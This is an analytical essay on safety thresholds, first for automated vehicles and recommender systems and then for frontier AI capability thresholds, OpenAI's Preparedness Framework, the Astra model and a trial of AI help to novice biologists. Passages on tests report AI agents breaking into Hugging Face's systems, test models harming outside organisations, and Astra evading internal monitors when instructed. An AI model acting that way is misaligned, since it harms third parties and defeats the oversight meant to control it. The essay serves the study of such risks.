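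Objectors reply that the four pedestrians get nothing in return for the added danger. Some people walk because they are too young, too old or too poor to travel by car, and they get no help from safer crossings that the government could build but doesn't. In the Leicester workshop for non-drivers, nobody thought most drivers were careful and competent, and participants said they felt unsafe in their area. Putting a price on risk can add to the unfairness. Poor people pay less to avoid a risk because they have less money, so a value calculated separately for each group would make a death in a poor village count for less. A government can avoid this by using one value for everyone.

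The British draft is largely in line with the objectors' view. It would have automated vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The accident-prevention charity RoSPA had earlier warned that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can hide important differences. But the draft doesn't define "disproportionate". Four extra deaths would be a 40% increase if ten pedestrians died each year before the update, and a 1% increase if 400 did. Clinch and Chamberlayne, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, object to other wording. Their law firm wants vehicles to take active steps to minimise risk, rather than only "seeking to" do so as in the draft. The firm also considers "being considerate around" vulnerable people too weak.

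If an analyst publishes only an expected cost, readers can't see who bears the harm. But the data behind a net figure of six lives saved also show ten saved and four lost, and a regulator can demand both the net figure and the breakdown. It can then cap the added risk to any group, much as HSE caps the risk to any person. Whether a net saving of six lives justifies four deaths among people who didn't choose the risk is still a moral question, but the breakdown at least makes it visible.

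### Whether public dread should count

People fear some deaths more than others. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that society accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft, which they take as a sign that acceptance is subjective. Part of the difference is that people travel much further by road. But official rules also treat deaths differently. In its guide, HSE doubled the value of preventing a death from cancer because people would pay more to avoid it, and its disaster limit applies specifically to accidents that kill many people at once.

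The argument against giving extra weight to dreaded deaths is that it can lead to more deaths overall. Suppose a government values preventing an especially frightening death twice as much as preventing an ordinary one. If it can spend 20 million dollars to prevent either one frightening death or two ordinary ones, it will be indifferent between them, and one more person may die as a result. Public fear can also rest on mistakes. Suraci's respondents guessed on average that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023. The official figure was 29,711. People who underestimate the danger of human drivers this badly may demand too much of automated ones.

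Supporters of counting dread can reply that fear is itself a harm, which may affect millions of people who never have an accident. Dread often reflects things that a death count leaves out, such as whether people chose the risk or could control it. A disaster that kills 50 people in one town can also do damage that 50 separate accidents don't, such as closing the town's school. If one shared software fault killed 20 people in an afternoon, fear might lead many passengers to return to driving themselves, and more of them might die as a result.

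The disagreement seems to persist even when people have better information. When the workshop participants discussed accident statistics, the figures mainly reinforced what they already believed. People who trusted drivers thought the number of deaths and serious injuries was proportionate to the amount of driving, while people who distrusted drivers thought it was high. The group was small, but its reactions suggest that some of the disagreement comes from values.

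A reasonable compromise is to correct factual mistakes first, then count any remaining concern as a separate cost. If a city spends an extra 5 million dollars because residents fear a machine, the budget should show that sum and the number of deaths from ordinary causes the money could have prevented. Adjusting the estimated probability of harm to reflect dread would be worse, because engineers would then work on the wrong hazards.

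### Harm that comes later

Varshney and Alemzadeh's threshold for harm excludes most advertising and recommendation systems. For example, a person who sees an advertisement for a lower-paid job instead of a better one may eventually have a worse life, but they don't consider this a safety issue because the consequence is too delayed and "only hypothetical". Varshney told a Carnegie Council audience that a wrong film recommendation may not be a safety concern either.

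There is a good argument for drawing the line there. Almost any decision can contribute to misery years later, and a safety engineer who had to consider every such chain of events would have no time for immediate dangers, such as a robot burning a patient. Many other causes intervene between an advertisement and a ruined career, and laws on discrimination and consumer protection may be better suited to such cases. Varshney and Alemzadeh add that these systems learn from billions of examples and that companies can compare two versions on millions of users, so little epistemic uncertainty remains.

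The paper's own loan example counts against using delay as the test. The paper describes wrong decisions in such applications as truly harmful and felt almost at once. A refused applicant feels the refusal at once, but much of the physical harm would come from years of breathing kerosene fumes. Asbestos also kills decades after exposure, and nobody concludes that it is safe because of the delay.

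It is also odd to exclude a harm for being "only hypothetical" under a definition of safety that requires developers to reduce epistemic uncertainty, because a harm that nobody has confirmed or ruled out is a case of that uncertainty. The billions of examples don't necessarily help, since they may contain no data on the harm. A company that compares two versions of a recommendation system for two weeks will learn very precisely which one gets more clicks, but almost nothing about its users' mental health in five years.

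Scale makes the omission more serious. If a system with a billion users contributes to one additional death per million users, it contributes to 1,000 deaths, even if no single recommendation looks dangerous. In 2022 a London coroner found that online material about depression, self-harm and suicide had contributed in more than a minimal way to the death of Molly Russell, aged 14. Algorithms had selected some of it without her requesting it. The inquest shows that the harm is not just hypothetical, but one case can't establish how common such deaths are.

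The EU took the broader view in its Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether their services, including their recommendation systems, could seriously damage people's physical or mental well-being. The exclusion still makes sense for a spam filter that loses an email or a service that suggests a dull film. But the developer of a system that selects what millions of teenagers see every day would need to follow some users for years before concluding that the system's errors are too mild to count as harm.

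## Safety thresholds for advanced AI models with little accident record

A company can measure the harm from a recommendation system by following its users for years, but waiting for evidence is far more dangerous when the first accident could be a disaster. Some researchers fear such a disaster from the most advanced general AI models, which can write programs and answer expert questions on almost any subject, and so might help someone make a biological weapon or attack essential computer systems. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety rules, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic loss. Almost no accidents of this kind have happened, so developers have to write their safety requirements without accident data.

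### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A risk threshold is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. HSE's limits on the yearly chance of death are also risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a beginner through making a known weapon, at which a model's developer has to add safeguards. It applies however likely anyone is to misuse the model.

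A risk threshold limits the harm directly, but nobody can yet estimate the risk well enough to apply one. Suppose that between 1 and 100 people a year would seriously try to cause a disaster with a model's help, that the model raises each person's chance of success by between one in a million and one in 1,000, and that a success would kill between 1,000 and a million people. The expected number of extra deaths is then between 0.001 and 100,000 a year, which is too wide a range to compare usefully with a limit. A capability threshold is easier to apply because a developer can already give the model a set of expert questions and mark the answers.

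This is the main reason developers mostly use capability thresholds. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls them the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that use them. The EU's AI Act uses an even simpler measure and presumes that a general model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Koessler and colleagues consider this measure useful only as a first filter.

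"Risk thresholds for frontier AI" recommends that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and rely mainly on those capabilities when deciding whether to release a model. Writing down the limit beforehand makes it harder for the company to persuade itself later that a finished product's risk is acceptable. But working out the capabilities still requires guesses about how many people would attempt an attack and how many would die. The company makes these guesses before the release decision, when it sets the threshold, and they are easy to forget once the threshold is a list of tasks.

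### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels in each of three areas. The table summarises two of the areas, and the third is AI that speeds up AI research.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without a person |
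| Cybersecurity | Removes obstacles to attacks on a large scale, for example by automating them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without a person, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| Response | Safeguards before release, and secure development | Safeguards during development too, and a halt until the company has specified them |

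OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better instructions or tools. This is sensible, but it means no test can prove that a model is below a given capability level.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, though it wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In tests, the model did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols but better than the average expert on a set of virology questions. Outside specialists spent several hours with a version that didn't refuse requests. They expected it to help people with laboratory experience considerably,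 but they also found mistakes that could set a partly trained person back by months.

OpenAI explained that small improvements from one model to the next can add up to a dangerous one. If each release made a novice 20% more likely to succeed, five releases would make success about two and a half times as likely. A developer who compared each model only with its predecessor might never find a change large enough to act on. OpenAI classified its GPT-5 reasoning model in the same way as ChatGPT agent. *Risky Business*, published by NTI, an organisation that works to prevent nuclear and biological disasters, praised the decision on ChatGPT agent as the kind of precaution that new technologies need.

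A year later, on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all uses in which the model acted on its own. In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI assigned Astra the Critical level in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September and released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with its most advanced cyber functions restricted.

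In both cases, a lack of evidence that the model was safe was enough for OpenAI to apply safeguards. This reverses the usual burden of proof, under which a manufacturer normally keeps selling a product until somebody finds evidence that it is dangerous. The company now applies the same rule to individual alerts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), if staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

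The precaution taken with Astra gave the company time to investigate, and further tests largely settled the question in 25 days. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with safeguards, and the doubt about that model remained. How long the doubt lasts affects how long a precaution has to stay in place, and therefore how burdensome it is.

### What the precaution costs if the fear is wrong

OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI took these measures partly because of the classification and partly because of an accident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

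The safeguards also burden users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that they may block legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. Delaying defensive work can cause harm. If the safeguards delay the repair of 1,000 software flaws by ten days each, and each open flaw has a one in 10,000 chance per day of leading to an attack, they cause one extra attack on average. If the model was never dangerous, no benefit offsets that harm.

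If the fear is right, the safeguards prevent only some of the harm. In tests that involved trying to bypass its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. A fair estimate of the safeguards' benefit has to include these failures.

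### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested directly whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned participants to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off. The judges didn't know which group each participant was in.

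Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40% and 19%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, they would have needed about 320 people in each group.

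Partial progress suggested a small benefit from AI. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it, and 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The model's estimate for completing the sequence of three tasks was only 1.32, lower than the near-tripling that multiplying 1.42 across the three tasks would give.

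The trial could understate or overstate the risk of a real attempt. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine, so more skilled users might have gained more. But the researchers also supplied a laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, which removed obstacles that a real attacker would face. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

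### What to do with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62

The High level in biology requires "meaningful" help but doesn't put a number on it. Suppose a developer counts doubling a novice's chance of success as meaningful. If the uncertainty in the 1.42 estimate is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 13% chance that the true figure is above 2. A rule that requires safeguards only once a doubling is proven would not trigger them, but a rule that requires them unless there is 95% confidence that the figure is below 2 would. If the developer had chosen a tripling instead, the chance that the true figure is above the threshold would be only about 1%, and neither rule would require safeguards.

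The same trial can therefore support either decision. The developer should state the size of the effect and the required confidence before seeing the data, because it could otherwise choose whichever values permit release.

The trial measured only the ratio, and even an exact ratio would not be enough to calculate the risk, which also depends on the chance of an attack without AI. Suppose that chance is 1% a year and an attack would kill 10,000 people, so the expected number of deaths is 100 a year. If every attacker used AI, a ratio of 1.42 would add 42 expected deaths a year, and a ratio of 2.62 would add 162. If the chance without AI were 0.01%, the same ratios would add a hundredth as many, 0.42 and 1.62.

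The trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, when newer models were already in use. A reassuring result for an old model is weak evidence about a more capable one. An alarming result would remain relevant for longer, because later models are unlikely to be less helpful unless their developers restrict them. A threshold could therefore treat reassuring evidence as out of date after the next substantial improvement, while keeping safeguards in place until new evidence justifies removing them. Since an eight-week trial can't be repeated for every release, developers would need faster tests whose results had matched those of such trials. Existing benchmarks seem poor for this purpose, because the models scored well on biology questions but hardly helped beginners finish the work.

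### Tests that were not isolated

Thresholds depend on tests, and testers usually assume that nothing a model does in a test can affect anyone outside it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured tests of its Claude models had harmed outside organisations. The models were running under different conditions from those the testers had assumed. OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face during a test with the same kind of fault. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes growing scrutiny of leading developers after such incidents.

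The assumption is especially dangerous because of how developers test models. To measure everything a model can do, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses requests and gives it the best tools available, so a test can be more dangerous than the released product. After recreating the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products at the time would probably have prevented it. The High level focuses on having safeguards in place before release, which is too late to prevent an accident during testing.

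OpenAI has since added barriers between its tests and the internet, designed to keep a model offline even if one part fails. As with the barriers around nuclear waste, a single mistake, such as a wrong setting, must not open them all.

### An operating domain for general AI

A vehicle's operational design domain lists the roads and weather it is designed for, but a general model has no such obvious limits. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes defining the domain with five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system through which harm could arise, characteristics such as race or disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors go through combinations of these to find hazards. For example, a skin-cancer model trained on too few pictures of dark skin may miss the disease in patients with dark skin.

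Khlaaf would assess a general model separately for each intended use, as aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design instead of aircraft in general. This makes the job smaller but still large, since the sample lists of 17 applications and 19 personal characteristics already give 323 combinations. The proposal also does not include a method for estimating the likelihood of a harm.

Attackers are a bigger problem. A car company can keep its cars off flooded roads, but a person who wants to misuse a model won't respect its list of intended uses, so the domain works only if the developer can enforce it. OpenAI attempts this with Astra by restricting advanced cyber work to a group of testers at first. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that current frameworks pay too little attention to who may obtain a capability, and proposes using the existing thresholds to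 assign levels of access.

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that managers approving a release under time pressure may sign safety documents, some of them written by AI, that look coherent but that nobody fully understands. Under their method, the decision-maker must show that they understand the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its surroundings and the argument for its safety. Suitable tests would ask them to explain each of these, make predictions and respond to challenges. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

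Khlaaf's method could have put "test environment" on the list of operating regimes, with access to outside systems as a hazard. Barrett and colleagues' method could have required someone to defend the assumption that there was no such access. Neither would replace a technical check of the connection, because a manager can explain a safeguard well even when an engineer has misconfigured it. The evidence for Barrett and colleagues' method is also thin, since they worked through two scenarios, one about a fictional robotics company, but haven't yet tried their tests on actual decision-makers.

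### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

OpenAI wrote its own thresholds, and its leadership can reject the advice of the internal group that judges whether a model has reached one. The company can also change which areas the thresholds cover. In 2025 it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk won't rise meaningfully. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

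Developers can reply that they have the most access to their models and that outsiders couldn't have run many of these tests without their help. OpenAI also twice chose the stricter classification when the evidence would have allowed it to wait, even though this put it at some disadvantage. Legal requirements now apply too. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document on how its practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the EU's code of practice for general models (OpenAI, 2026).

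The reply is convincing about measurement but much less so about how much risk is acceptable. A developer may know best what its model can do, but that gives it no special authority to decide how much danger other people should accept. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds. A regulator could set the limit and the required confidence, and the developer could then propose tests that outside experts can check.

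### Where precaution should stop

A critic can object that if "cannot rule out" is enough to trigger safeguards, every model will trigger them. Nobody can prove that a model will never help with a disaster, and a developer who required such proof would never release anything.

Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a capability only if tests can measure it and it has a plausible path to harm that is severe, not already possible with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude many vague fears. The measurability requirement is questionable, though, because it can exclude a danger when the least is known about it. OpenAI puts some of these dangers in a separate research category, which is better than ignoring them but usually triggers weaker duties.

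A developer can set a threshold for each precaution by comparing its cost with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability would cause 1,000 units of harm on average if released without safeguards. Safeguards cost 2 units and prevent half the harm, so they are worthwhile if the probability that the model has the capability is above 0.4%. Abandoning the model costs 50 units and prevents all the harm. This costs 48 units more than safeguards and prevents another 500 units of harm if the capability exists, so it is better than safeguards only if the probability is above 9.6%. At a probability of 3%, the developer should add safeguards and continue.

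In this calculation, precaution stops being worthwhile below a certain probability of harm, which depends on the estimated severity. If the harm could be 100,000 units, abandoning the model becomes worthwhile at a probability of about one in 1,000. No capability test can measure a probability that small, so the decision would depend almost entirely on judgement. The developer can still avoid an indefinite halt by stating what evidence would end the halt and by what date it will look for that evidence. If the date passes without an answer, somebody has to decide again whether to accept the risk, and that person should not be the only one who profits from the release.
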